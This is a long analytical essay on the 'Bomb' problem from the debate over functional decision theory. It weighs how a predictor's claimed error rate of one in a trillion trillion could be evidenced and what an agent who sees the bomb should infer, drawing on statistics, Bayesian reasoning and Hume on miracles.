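A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* compared three of these policies for a predictor who never errs. Always taking Left came out best, at no cost, and taking Right only if there is a bomb came out worst, at a cost of $100. That is correct if the predictor forecasts the response, although always taking Right also costs $100. If the predictor forecasts the box taken, the agent that takes Right only if there is a bomb loses $100 × q, which may be zero.

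The difference also affects what counts as an error. Suppose the predictor's simulation malfunctions, so she wrongly expects an agent to take Right and plants a bomb. If the agent sees the bomb and takes Right, her prediction comes true, and anyone who compares her predictions with the boxes agents took will count it as a success despite the malfunction. If the agent takes Left, they will count the same malfunction as a failure.

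### Helpful and hostile predictors

Achmiz in effect proposed taking Right only if there is a bomb, which means following FDT except when the predictor has made a mistake and Left contains a bomb. Heighn objected that a malevolent predictor could exploit this policy by always planting a bomb, so that the agent would always have to pay. Heighn wrote that the policy's cost depends on how "mean" the agent thinks the predictor is.

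Heighn then worked out how mean the predictor would have to be for always taking Left to be the better policy. With D at $1 million and an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, always taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000, or $10⁻¹⁸, on average. Achmiz's policy costs q × $100, so always taking Left is better if q is more than 10⁻²⁰. The agent can be almost completely sure that the predictor is kind and still do better on average by always taking Left.

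Achmiz replied that a malevolent predictor could do worse to Left-takers, by "mistakenly" predicting Right and leaving them to burn. Heighn answered that if her error rate really is 10⁻²⁴ for agents who always take Left, she can't do this more than once in a trillion trillion times. That is correct for the stated case. But the same error rate doesn't protect an agent that takes Right only if there is a bomb, because the predictor can plant a bomb for that agent every time without making a mistake.

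A helpful predictor would choose the other prediction that comes true, which is Left. She would leave the box empty, and the agent would take it for free. If q is exactly zero, taking Right only if there is a bomb is better than always taking Left at every positive error rate, because the agent pays nothing and never burns. So with the same ε of 10⁻²⁴, FDT recommends Left if the predictor is hostile and Right if she is certain to be helpful.

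Since q is the probability before the agent looks, an FDT agent doesn't replace it with 1 on seeing the bomb, even if the bomb seems to settle the question of helpfulness. A low q still counts in favour of taking Right after the predictor has planted a bomb, unlikely as that was.

Whether q is high or low may depend only on what the predictor shows the simulation, not on whether she is kind or cruel. If she shows a bomb to a simulated agent that takes Right only if there is a bomb, the agent takes Right and she plants a real one, so q is close to 1. If she shows it an empty Left, the agent takes Left and she leaves the real box empty unless the simulation malfunctions, so q is only ε. FDT takes Right at every error rate when the simulation saw no bomb, because εD can't be less than εC. If she tosses a fair coin to decide what to show, q is about ½.

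One participant told Achmiz that MacAskill had specified the case incorrectly. The participant said the predictor has to be forecasting what the agent will do if she leaves her note, and that without this assumption FDT says to take Right. The table doesn't support such a general claim. Without the assumption, FDT still says to take Left if q is above εD/C, which is very small at MacAskill's error rate unless burning is astronomically bad. The missing detail matters more at higher error rates. If the predictor errs once in 100,000 times and D is $1 million, always taking Left costs $10 on average. An FDT agent then takes Left if q is above 10% and Right if it is below, but she can't tell from MacAskill's description which is the case.

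Soares also commented in the thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*. According to Heighn's summary of those comments, Soares considered the problem description incomplete because it gives the predictor's failure rate without saying which players the predictor had faced or over what history. This objection seems fair, since a single failure rate can't settle what the agent should do when the predictor treats different policies so differently.

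### The case restated

Elias Schmied rewrites the case to remove these gaps in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), a post that presents FDT as cooperation with one's past self. He considers the original confusing and underspecified, and cites a comment on it by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. He suggests calling the new version "Bomb*".

In Bomb*, a long-dead predictor called Omega forecast what the agent would do "when faced with exactly this situation", which includes seeing a bomb in Left. The rule for placing the bomb is unchanged. The agent knows that Omega's failure rate "in this situation" is one in a trillion trillion. Schmied leaves out the note, so the question of when Omega wrote it doesn't arise, and the simulation, which he thinks unnecessary. He also replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb in Right that takes hours to clean up. The agent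 is the last person alive, and so has more reason to mind the cleaning than the loss of $100.

With these changes, the losses are those in the table's middle column. Omega's mood no longer matters, because he has to plant a bomb for any agent he expects to take Right on seeing one. The threshold is again C / (C + D), where C is now the nuisance of the cleaning, and an FDT agent still takes Left. Critics of FDT can therefore accept the new wording without weakening their objection, and defenders can no longer reply that the simulation might have seen an empty box.

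Even so, the details are easy to get wrong. In the first version of his post, Schmied wrote that an agent committed to Right would take Right even if Omega erred and put nothing in the other box. A reader pointed out that Omega forecasts only the response to a visible bomb, so the agent doesn't need to commit to anything for when there is no bomb, and can take the empty box. Schmied agreed and said he would correct the post.

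The phrase "in this situation" has to cover every forecast Omega makes about how agents would respond to a bomb, including his forecasts about agents who never see one. If it covered only agents who saw a bomb, the failure rate would be the share of them who then took Left. That share could be tiny because hardly anyone takes a box with a bomb in it, and it wouldn't determine how often agents who take Left find a bomb.

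Another reader asked whether Omega's failures are wrong predictions or mistakes in placing the bomb after a correct prediction. If the total error rate is the same, the expected losses don't change, because a Left-taker who finds a bomb burns either way. But the prediction error rate alone is not enough to calculate those losses. Suppose Omega mispredicts once in a trillion trillion times but puts the wrong thing in the box once in a thousand. If burning is as bad as losing $1 million and the cleaning is as bad as losing $100, a Left-taker loses about $1,000 on average and a Right-taker about $99.90, so an FDT agent takes Right.

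## Could anyone have good evidence of an error rate of one in a trillion trillion?

MacAskill tells the agent the predictor's failure rate but not how anyone knows it. Someone could have counted the predictor's past mistakes, or worked out from her methods how often she should be wrong. Either kind of evidence could support taking Left, but only if it applies to agents who would take a box with a bomb in it, and such agents are probably rare.

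### Three readings of the rate

A commenter in the 2021 thread under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* listed three things the figure might be:

- an observed frequency, which someone obtained by checking an immense number of predictions
- a theoretical average over some assumed population of agents, which may or may not include any that decide as this agent does
- an upper bound on the error rate for every agent in every situation

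The commenter first defended taking Left by imagining a billion Left-takers and a billion Right-takers who each face the case once a day. Each Right-taker pays more than $30,000 a year, while the Left-takers pay nothing and one of them burns every few trillion years. These calculations are correct if the stated error rate is an upper bound for every agent. The commenter then decided that the rate was only a frequency in some unknown sample, withdrew the argument, and concluded that FDT recommends Right.

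For FDT to recommend Left, it is enough to have an upper bound on the predictor's error rate for Left-takers, rather than for every agent. That bound can be far looser than one in a trillion trillion. If burning is as bad as losing $1 million, FDT recommends Left whenever the error rate is below about 1 in 10,000. But an observed frequency or a population average may be no evidence of the error rate for Left-takers.

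### How an average can hide the Left-takers

The verdict depends heavily on ε_L, the rate at which the predictor mistakes Left-takers for Right-takers, and little on ε_R, the rate of the opposite mistake. With D at $1 million, an ε_L of 10% costs a Left-taker $100,000 on average, while an ε_R of 10% saves a Right-taker $10.

Her overall error rate mixes the two. If λ is the share of Left-takers among the agents she predicts, then

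ε = λε_L + (1 − λ)ε_R.

A predictor who forecasts Right for everyone is wrong only about Left-takers, so her overall error rate is λ. If one agent in a trillion trillion is a Left-taker, she errs as often as MacAskill's predictor. Yet every Left-taker who meets her finds a bomb, and an FDT agent who knew how she worked would pay the $100.

The same formula also gives some support to Left. Since λε_L can't exceed ε, ε_L is at most ε/λ. With D at $1 million, a true population average of 10⁻²⁴ guarantees that ε_L is below the threshold as long as more than about one agent in 10²⁰ is a Left-taker. If one in a billion is, ε_L is at most 10⁻¹⁵. So a population average tells us more than the commenter thought about an agent willing to take the bomb, provided that the population contains even a tiny fraction of Left-takers and the agent resembles them. The average does tell us little, as the commenter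 thought, if the population contains no Left-takers or if this agent reasons in some way that the others don't.

### ObeyBot and SpiteBot

Another participant in the thread imagined an agent called ObeyBot, which cares only about making the prediction come true. Even a predictor who chooses her forecasts at random would have a perfect record against ObeyBots, so a trillion trillion successes against them would be no evidence of skill.

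In the bomb case, ObeyBot behaves exactly like a prudent person, or a CDT or EDT agent, who takes Right only if there is a bomb. A predictor who tossed a coin for each such agent would never make a visible mistake if observers judged her by the boxes the agents take. If her forecasts are about how agents would respond to a bomb, she is wrong about half of these agents, but she leaves the box empty for that half, so nobody sees how they would have responded.

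The participant concluded that the case must also assume that the predictor's accuracy comes from her own ability, not from which agents she happened to face, and that it extends to agents like this one. This seems right, because without that assumption even an enormous record is compatible with a predictor who can't tell a Left-taker from anyone else.

SpiteBot, the opposite of ObeyBot, infers the forecast from the open boxes and takes the box that wasn't forecast. It therefore takes Left if there is a bomb and pays $100 for Right if there isn't. The participant asserted that no predictor can be more than 0% accurate about SpiteBot. That is true if the predictor forecasts which box SpiteBot will take and lets it see the result, but not if she forecasts how it would respond to a bomb. SpiteBot would always take Left on seeing a bomb, so she can forecast this correctly every time and leave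 Left empty. SpiteBot then takes Right, but her forecast is still correct because it was only about what SpiteBot would do if it saw a bomb.

The commenter who listed the three readings thought the upper bound for every agent was "definitely false", because no predictor could consistently predict an agent that harms itself. SpiteBot is a counterexample to the bound if the forecast is about which box the agent takes. But an agent that always takes Left is also willing to harm itself, and it is easy to predict, because a forecast of Left comes true and nobody is hurt.

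The claim may be appealing because of a selection effect. A Left-taker burns only if the forecast was wrong, so every predictor has a success rate of zero among agents who burned. Similarly, a smoke alarm has a success rate of zero among the fires it missed, however few there were.

The participant who invented SpiteBot also recommended imitating it in unwelcome cases like this one. A predictor who wants to be accurate can't show a bomb to an agent that will defy her, so such an agent should almost never see one. But an agent that defies her only when there is a bomb, and otherwise acts in its own interest, takes Left whether or not there is a bomb. FDT also recommends always taking Left, and the advice is only as well supported as the evidence that the predictor can recognise agents who do so.

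### How many trials would it take?

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to estimate a treatment's risk and nobody in the trial has been harmed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffered the event, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most 3/n.

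*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact version. If the true error rate is π and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of π that makes this probability 5%. For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05.

To show in this way that the error rate is below 10⁻²⁴, a tester would need about 3 × 10²⁴ predictions without a mistake. Testing everyone now alive once a second would take more than 11 million years. But an FDT agent only needs to know that ε_L is below the threshold, and showing that takes far fewer trials for moderate values of D.

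| Loss from burning (D) | Threshold for ε_L | Correct forecasts of Left-takers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $14.2 million (official US figure) | 1 in 142,000 | about 430,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| $10²⁶ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

At one trial a minute, 30,000 trials would take about three weeks. No possible test could establish the error rate of one in a trillion trillion in MacAskill's case, but a rate that low is unnecessary unless burning is astronomically bad.

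The trials in the last column must all involve Left-takers. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or gender. The bound for each subgroup is then based on its own numbers. If a trillion trillion correct forecasts included only three about Left-takers, the exact formula would give an upper bound of 63% for ε_L. The other forecasts would be relevant only if there were some reason to think the predictor handles both kinds of agent the same way.

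An agent that maximises expected utility shouldn't treat the 95% bound as the error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such bounds can backfire when people use them in later decision calculations to be conservative. Suppose the predictor has been right about 20,000 Left-takers and wrong about none, and D is $1 million. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 20,000. At that rate a Left-taker's expected loss would be $150, so the agent would take Right. But the bound is pessimistic, and expected utility depends on the average over all the values the error rate might have. If the agent began by thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, that average is now about 1 in 20,000. A Left-taker's expected loss is then $50, and Left is better.

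By this method, about 10,000 successes are enough, a third of the number in the table. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing initial ignorance, gives about 5,000. Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the available information to choose the starting probabilities. In the bomb case, that information includes whatever the agent knows about how the predictor works.

### What would a useful test look like?

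Counting Left-takers is harder than the table suggests. The predictor may correctly forecast that a Left-taker would take the bomb, or wrongly forecast the same about a prudent agent. In both cases the agent finds Left empty and takes it, so someone watching the boxes can't tell the correct forecast from the wrong one.

A tester could get around this by having the predictor write down how each agent would respond to a bomb, and then showing every agent a convincing fake bomb. The agents would have to believe that the usual rule for placing the bomb applied. An FDT agent that knew every agent would find a bomb would take Right, because its choice would not affect whether it found one.

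*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) recommends randomised trials, among other methods, for vetting a predictor who claims a great track record. Such trials can show whether she is tracking an agent's decision process or only something correlated with it, such as a gene. In the bomb case, the tester could pick agents at random and persuade them to become Left-takers. A predictor who relied on their genes would keep predicting Right for many of them, while one who simulated their reasoning would notice the change.

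The post also recommends treating two processes as equivalent only over the range of inputs on which someone has tried and failed to make them diverge. This limits what even a good test can establish about the bomb case, because thirty thousand agents who faced fake bombs might have little in common with the last person in the universe facing a real one. The rule of three assumes that the next trial is like the previous ones, which no number of trials can prove.

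### If the figure comes from a calculation

Perhaps nobody counted errors at all, and an engineer calculated the rate from the design of the simulator. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability is only the probability of the event if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

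In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety argument for a particle collider, which had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

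In the bomb case, let X be a wrong forecast about a Left-taker. When P(X | A) is 10⁻²⁴, it adds practically nothing to the total probability of X, and a calculated rate of 10⁻¹² would lead to the same choice. The total depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw multiplied by a flawed simulator's error rate. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, Left is better when a flawed simulator would get fewer than about 10% of Left-takers wrong with D at $1 million, or fewer than about 1% with D at $10 million. If a flawed simulator is no better than a coin toss, a Left-taker burns once in 2,000 times. The expected loss is then $500 with D at $1 million, and the FDT agent takes Right.

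Flaws might well affect Left-takers in particular. Ord and colleagues mention a bug in a widely used search routine in Java's standard libraries that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only in searches of very large lists. If the predictor's engineers tested their simulator mostly on prudent agents, they could likewise miss a fault that affected only Left-takers.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an even more extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is much larger than the estimated chance of disaster.

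Tiny probabilities can still be meaningful. Ord and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's point that running a lottery requires predicting probabilities below one in a million. Anyone can calculate that the chance of 80 fair coins all landing heads is about one in 1.2 trillion trillion. But this holds only if the coins are fair, and a person who saw 80 heads might reasonably check for two-headed coins.

Independent checks also help, because the conclusion is wrong only if all of them fail. If two simulators each have a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. That would be enough to justify taking Left with D at $10 million, even if two flawed simulators were always wrong about Left-takers. Reaching one in a trillion trillion would take eight such simulators, and it is hard to believe that the eight teams building them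 would share no mistaken assumption about how agents decide.

The variant of FDT in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes this kind of doubt part of the decision procedure. The agent looks for a match between its own decision process and some process in the world, such as a simulation, and weights the benefit of acting on the match by the probability that the match is real. If it finds no match worth acting on, it chooses as a CDT agent would. Such an agent would therefore take Right if it had no good evidence that the predictor can recognise Left-takers.

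### Predictions that are right for the right reasons

In the 2021 thread, Said Achmiz asked how anyone could come to believe, with even 50% confidence, that a predictor was perfect. Soares thought this made prediction seem more mysterious than it is. A coin toss correctly predicts a choice between two boxes half the time, and doing better isn't hard. Soares proposed a small game with a few dollars in boxes. Achmiz had explained at length in public how to choose in such cases, so Soares expected other readers to agree that Soares could predict Achmiz's choice more often than not.

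In Soares's everyday example, a girlfriend forecasts whether Soares will want dinner. Sometimes she reasons badly and gets it wrong, and sometimes she overlooks something, such as a late lunch, but is right by luck. Often, though, she is right for the right reasons. While deciding in the supermarket whether to buy food for her too, Soares can work out what she will have done if she reasoned correctly.

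This reply can cover cases that a track record doesn't. A predictor who understands why an agent acts as it does can forecast its response to something it has never met, including a bomb. Evidence that she understands an agent's reasons could therefore apply to Left-takers even if she had never predicted one. The reply also answers Achmiz's question, because people routinely have good evidence that someone can predict them.

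But the accuracy in these examples is far too low for the bomb case. A predictor who is right 90% of the time is more than accurate enough for Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent needs only 50.05%. With D at $1 million, a predictor who is wrong about one Left-taker in ten costs a Left-taker $100,000 on average.

Soares also described an agent that had inspected the predictor's hardware and source code and was 90% confident that she worked as she seemed to, leaving 10% for a misreading of the code, cosmic rays, and other surprises. Soares used these figures to argue, correctly, that the agent can still ask what it should do if the prediction was accurate. But if the agent has to make one choice for all the possibilities, 10% is a lot of doubt. With D at $1 million, Left is better only if, in that remaining 10%, the predictor would still mispredict fewer than about one in 1,000 Left-takers.

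## What should an agent believe when it sees the bomb?

An agent in the bomb case sees a bomb in Left and has been told about the predictor, her error rate and her rule for placing the bomb. Its decision may depend on whether it still believes this account after seeing the bomb. The agent can use probability theory to calculate how much the bomb should lower its confidence in the account. To do this, it must estimate which box it is disposed to take, but it doesn't have to choose between CDT, EDT and FDT.

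### Explanations of the bomb

There are at least five ways to explain what the agent sees:

- The setup is true. If the agent is a Left-taker, the predictor has made one of her extremely rare errors. If it is a Right-taker, she was correct.
- The predictor is worse than claimed, or never existed. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* would accept no evidence of an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, and suspected that a sadist had arranged the scene and might have put bombs in both boxes or under the floor.
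- She predicted something else. She may have simulated the agent with the boxes closed, for example, and found that it played safe and took Right.
- The bomb isn't real. The agent may be hallucinating, or looking at a convincing fake.
- The agent is inside the predictor's simulation, and so is the bomb.

Seeing the bomb supports an explanation only if that explanation makes a bomb likely, and some mistakes about the setup don't. For example, a predictor who simulated the agent in front of an empty Left box would hardly ever plant a bomb, so that mistake explains the bomb no better than a wrong prediction about an agent who takes Left. But if a prankster puts a bomb in every Left box, the agent is certain to see one.

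In this section, a setup is broken if the bomb's presence doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing it. This includes cases where a prankster placed the bomb, where the predictor tossed a coin, and where the predictor forecast some other decision. The calculation below combines these cases into a single hypothesis and excludes fake bombs and simulations, which are covered later.

### What a Left-taker should conclude

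Bayes's rule says how to revise the odds between two hypotheses in the light of evidence. Multiply the old odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the evidence:

new odds of a broken setup = old odds × P(bomb | broken) / P(bomb | true)

Suppose the agent starts out very trusting, and thinks there is only a one in a million chance that the setup is broken. Suppose also that a broken setup puts a bomb in Left half the time. If the agent is certain that it is a Left-taker, a true setup gives it a bomb with probability 10⁻²⁴. The new odds are

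10⁻⁶ × 0.5 / 10⁻²⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁷.

The agent was almost sure that the setup was true, and should now think it broken at odds of about 500 quadrillion to one.

The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed figures. If broken setups produced a bomb only once in a billion times, the odds would still be a billion to one in favor of a broken setup. If they produce one half the time, as originally assumed, a genuine error is the likelier explanation only if the agent started with less than a two in a trillion trillion chance that the setup was broken. Nobody could reasonably be that confident, given how hard it is to find good evidence for the stated error rate.

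An agent can also doubt the stated error rate without thinking the predictor is a fraud. Suppose a Left-taker initially thinks there is a one in a million chance that the predictor gets one Left-taker in 1,000 wrong. After seeing the bomb, the Left-taker should consider this 10¹⁵ times as likely as the stated error rate.

### What a Right-taker should conclude

A Right-taker in a true setup finds a bomb nearly every time, so P(bomb | true) is almost exactly 1. With the same starting figures, the new odds of a broken setup are

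10⁻⁶ × 0.5 / 1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The Right-taker expected a bomb and learns almost nothing from finding one. The chance that the setup is broken falls from one in a million to about one in two million.

So seeing the bomb is a one-in-a-trillion-trillion event only for a Left-taker, though much of the discussion describes it as that unlikely for anyone. In the thread under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Vaniver wrote that the case conditions on the predictor's one failure in a trillion trillion, and compared critics of Left-takers to people who call passengers morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski likewise wrote that the situation, as described, has a one in a trillion trillion chance of occurring. Both were defending agents who take Left, for whom the description is accurate.

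A participant in the 2021 thread thought the case unfair because it depends on such an unlikely event. Heighn, though a defender of FDT, disagreed, writing that the scenario is "only unlikely if the agent left-boxes" and is very likely if the agent takes Right.

MacAskill stipulates only that the predictor predicted Right and planted a bomb, so she got it wrong only if the agent takes Left. Said Achmiz overlooked this when arguing that she must be fallible because "it's also stipulated that the predictor got it wrong this time". As Heighn pointed out, Achmiz would take Right, which would make the prediction correct. Achmiz also revised her record from one error in a trillion trillion predictions to two, but an agent who takes Right should count another success. For an agent who takes Left, adding a second error isn't enough, because the record itself is now hard to believe.

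### An agent that is unsure of itself

Few people could be certain how they would respond to a real bomb, even if they had defended taking Left for years. Let w be the probability, before the agent looks, that it is a Left-taker. In a true setup, the probability of a bomb is

wε + (1 − w)(1 − ε),

which is very close to 1 − w unless w is almost exactly 1. The table assumes, as before, a one in a million chance of a broken setup and an even chance of a bomb if it is broken. It also assumes that the agent's disposition has no bearing on whether the setup is broken.

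| Agent's confidence that it is a Left-taker | Chance of a bomb if the setup is true | Chance that the setup is broken, after seeing the bomb | Chance that it is a Left-taker, after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost 1 (odds of 5 × 10¹⁷ to 1) | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | About 1 in 20,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 50% | 50% | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 2 million |
| Certain that it is not | Almost 1 | About 1 in 2 million | 0 |

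An agent that starts out 99% sure it would take Left becomes about 99.995% sure it will take Right after seeing the bomb. If the setup is true, the agent has misjudged itself, which had a 1% chance. The chance that the setup is broken and the agent sees a bomb was only one in two million, since a broken setup produces a bomb half the time. So the agent mainly changes its belief about its own disposition and still trusts the setup.

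The agent should doubt the setup more than its belief that it takes Left only if, before it saw the bomb, its chance of being a Right-taker was less than about one in two million. No human knows their own character well enough to be that sure, but an agent that could inspect its own decision procedure might.

Some of Heighn's remarks make sense as advice to an agent that is unsure of itself. "If I ever find myself in the Bomb scenario, I Right-box," Heighn wrote, because the predictor's model must already have taken Right. Heighn also maintained that Left is the correct decision, which Achmiz called a contradiction. The two statements are consistent if the first is a forecast, because a person can think Left is correct and still treat seeing the bomb as strong evidence that they won't take Left.

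But Heighn went further and described taking Right as a logical necessity, like two calculators agreeing on a sum. This claim is too strong even if the setup is true, because the predictor can err. Another participant noted that the agent might be inside the simulation, where it could still take Left, and Heighn called this an excellent point. An agent that already knows it is a Left-taker can't draw Heighn's conclusion and should doubt the setup instead.

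The bomb is evidence about what the agent will do, even while the agent is still choosing. This may seem odd, but *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a philosophy paper, distinguishes the practical question of what to do from the predictive question of what one will do. Practical reasons bear on the first question and evidence bears on the second. The agent's wish not to burn is a reason to take Right, but the predictor's expectation that it would take Right is not.

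The agent can also settle what it will do by deciding. If it infers from the bomb that it will probably take Right but then firmly decides to take Left, the first row of the table applies, and it should think the setup is almost certainly broken. Its trust in the setup can therefore change as it deliberates, even though the contents of the boxes stay the same.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

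The calculations so far assume that the agent knows it is real and not a simulation. Suppose the setup is as described and the predictor shows every simulated agent a bomb. An agent that takes Left then sees a simulated bomb every time and a real bomb once in a trillion trillion times. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* concluded that, if the predictor works this way, "you are almost certainly a simulation".

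If simulated and real sightings count equally, a Left-taker can compare three explanations with the same starting figures as before:

- inside the simulation: about 1
- in a broken setup: 5 × 10⁻⁷
- a genuine error: 10⁻²⁴

On this way of counting, the Left-taker hardly needs to doubt the setup, because the setup itself leads it to expect simulated bombs. (A Right-taker sees a bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so it has about an even chance of being in either.)

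The argument works only if a simulated agent can experience looking at a bomb. Another commenter suggested that a predictor might forecast a person's behavior accurately without explicitly simulating them. MacAskill's predictor does run a simulation, but the simulation might not be conscious. The same commenter mentioned the possible reply that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must be conscious too.

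A Left-taker doesn't have to settle this. Let s be the probability that the simulated agent would have an experience like the Left-taker's. If simulated sightings are weighted by s, being in the simulation remains a better explanation than a broken setup as long as s is above about one in two million. Lower values seem to require more confidence about consciousness than anyone could have. But if the agent somehow knows that it is real, the odds return to 5 × 10¹⁷ to one in favour of a broken setup.

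### Which belief should give way?

An agent that is sure it is a real Left-taker can't easily believe both that the bomb is there and that the predictor errs as rarely as stated. A participant in the 2021 thread described a similar case involving TitForTatBot, a program that plays repeated prisoner's dilemmas by copying its opponent's previous move. It sees a record of a game in which it defected 100 times while its opponent cooperated 100 times. TitForTatBot would never have played like that, so the record is false and somebody has lied to it.

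Achmiz agreed that an agent should sometimes question what it seems to know, since otherwise it would be easy to fool. Achmiz also agreed that an FDT agent who finds the bomb could reasonably conclude that something was wrong, but argued that it should doubt the predictor before it doubts the bomb. An error rate of one in a trillion trillion is an outlandish claim, and the agent may not have all the information about the predictor's past performance, whereas it can see the bomb. "I'll trust the evidence of my senses", Achmiz wrote, before trusting stories about a long-dead predictor. The commenter who thought the agent was more likely misinformed about the predictor reached the same conclusion without arguing for it.

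Another commenter under MacAskill's post instead treated what the agent knows about the predictor as certain, and asked whether the agent's eyesight was reliable enough to outweigh an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. No one's eyesight is that reliable. Suppose the agent has a one in a billion chance of seeing a bomb that isn't there. If the predictor's error rate were beyond question, an agent that takes Left should think, at odds of about 10¹⁵ to one, that the bomb it sees isn't there.

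Achmiz's order of doubt therefore depends on how likely sight and testimony each were to fail, not on a general rule that sight beats testimony. With a one in a million chance of a broken setup and a one in a billion chance of a false sighting, a broken setup is 500 times as likely as an imaginary bomb. Those figures seem fair to both sides, if anything generous to the story about the predictor. The agent can also look at the bomb again from another angle, but can no longer question the predictor. So Achmiz is right that a real Left-taker should give up the story about the predictor before the belief that there is a bomb.

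Soares responded to the case by denying that there was a bomb to explain: "I see no bombs, and lose $0." People confidently deny things that are far more probable than one in a trillion trillion, so Soares felt entitled to deny this too. As a forecast by a Left-taker who trusts the setup, the denial is reasonable. It doesn't say what a Left-taker should believe if the forecast fails. (Soares had a further argument, that taking Left would refute the problem statement itself.)

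When Soares did consider meeting the bomb in real life, Soares gave an answer close to Achmiz's. Soares expected that evidence of a malfunctioning predictor "almost certainly would exist", and also wouldn't believe in the predictor from the scene alone. Someone who wakes up in a room with a bomb at one exit and a $100 fee at the other has no reason to think the bomb would have been absent if they had been willing to take it. They would need many other specific observations before even considering such a predictor.

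Vladimir Nesov, who had compared the agent to a function with a definite output for "green sky", rejected the assumption that an agent that sees something must be somewhere real. He held that there are facts about what a decision procedure would go through in producing an output, even if nobody ever runs it on that input. On this view, seeing a bomb is part of working out what the procedure does when given a bomb as input, so it doesn't establish that there is a bomb, or even that anyone is running the procedure.

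Achmiz replied that whatever happens to an agent is real by definition, and that an agent in a situation it considers impossible must be wrong about what is possible or about which situation it is in. Part of the dispute was over the word "impossible", which Nesov also applied to events with very low probability.

Nesov's point explains how a policy can cover situations that never arise, and FDT needs it for that purpose. But it seems to add little to the simulation hypothesis for an agent that is trying to work out where it is. The agent can assign probabilities to being in the real room and to being in the predictor's simulation, but it is hard to see what probability it could assign to being a calculation that nobody carries out.

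### Miracles and lottery numbers

In "Of Miracles", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In his problem, witnesses report the improbable event and the listener's own experience counts against it. In the bomb case, the agent sees the apparent event for itself and relies on testimony for how improbable it is. A Left-taker can still ask whether it would be more miraculous for the predictor to have made this error or for the agent's information about her to be false. The error would be far more miraculous, so the agent should not believe that she made it.

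Hume's test, however, gives absurd results in other cases if it is read as a simple comparison of two probabilities. Richard Price, who had Bayes's essay on probability published, objected that people rightly believe newspaper reports of lottery results. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number once in 1,000 times. It reports that ticket 482,913 has won. The chance of that ticket winning was one in a million, much lower than the chance of a misprint. Yet the reader should be 99.9% sure that the report is true.

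The reader can trust the paper because its misprints could have produced any of the other numbers. If ticket 482,913 had lost, the chance of a misprint giving exactly that number would have been about one in a billion. The odds in favour of the report are therefore

10⁻⁶ × 0.999 / 10⁻⁹ = 999.

The number was improbable if the report was true, but a thousand times more improbable if it was false.

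The result changes if the rival explanation favours a particular number. Suppose a friend holds ticket 482,913 and says that it has won. If the friend would make this claim falsely once in 1,000 times, as a joke, the odds are about 1,000 to one against the ticket having won. Its prior chance of winning is still one in a million, but a friend who is joking has no reason to name any other ticket.

The same reasoning explains why 80 heads in a row should make a person check for a two-headed coin. Every other particular sequence of 80 tosses is just as improbable, but a jumbled one gives no reason to suspect the coin.

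To a Left-taker, the bomb is like the friend's ticket or the 80 heads. A prankster, a coin-tossing predictor or a simulation of the agent with the boxes closed could each easily put a bomb in Left, while the setup as described would almost never do so. The agent should reject that setup because these other explanations, though unlikely at first, make the bomb so much more probable, and not just because the predictor's error is improbable.

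John Earman used Bayesian reasoning of this kind against Hume in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), and Millican (2013) defends Hume in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. One of Earman's charges is that Hume's supposed proof is little more than a dogmatic assumption about uniform experience. An agent could be similarly dogmatic about the predictor by giving a broken setup a probability of exactly zero. A Left-taker who did so could never doubt the setup, however many bombs it saw, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

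## What should an agent do if the setup may be false?

When choosing a policy, an FDT agent can account for the chance that the setup is broken. Let h be the probability, before the agent looks in the boxes, that the setup is broken, and let b be the chance that a broken setup has a bomb in Left. Assume, as before, that the agent takes Left if it is empty and that its policy does not affect whether the setup is broken. Assume too that taking Right costs C and is safe whether or not the setup is broken.

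### The losses with doubt included

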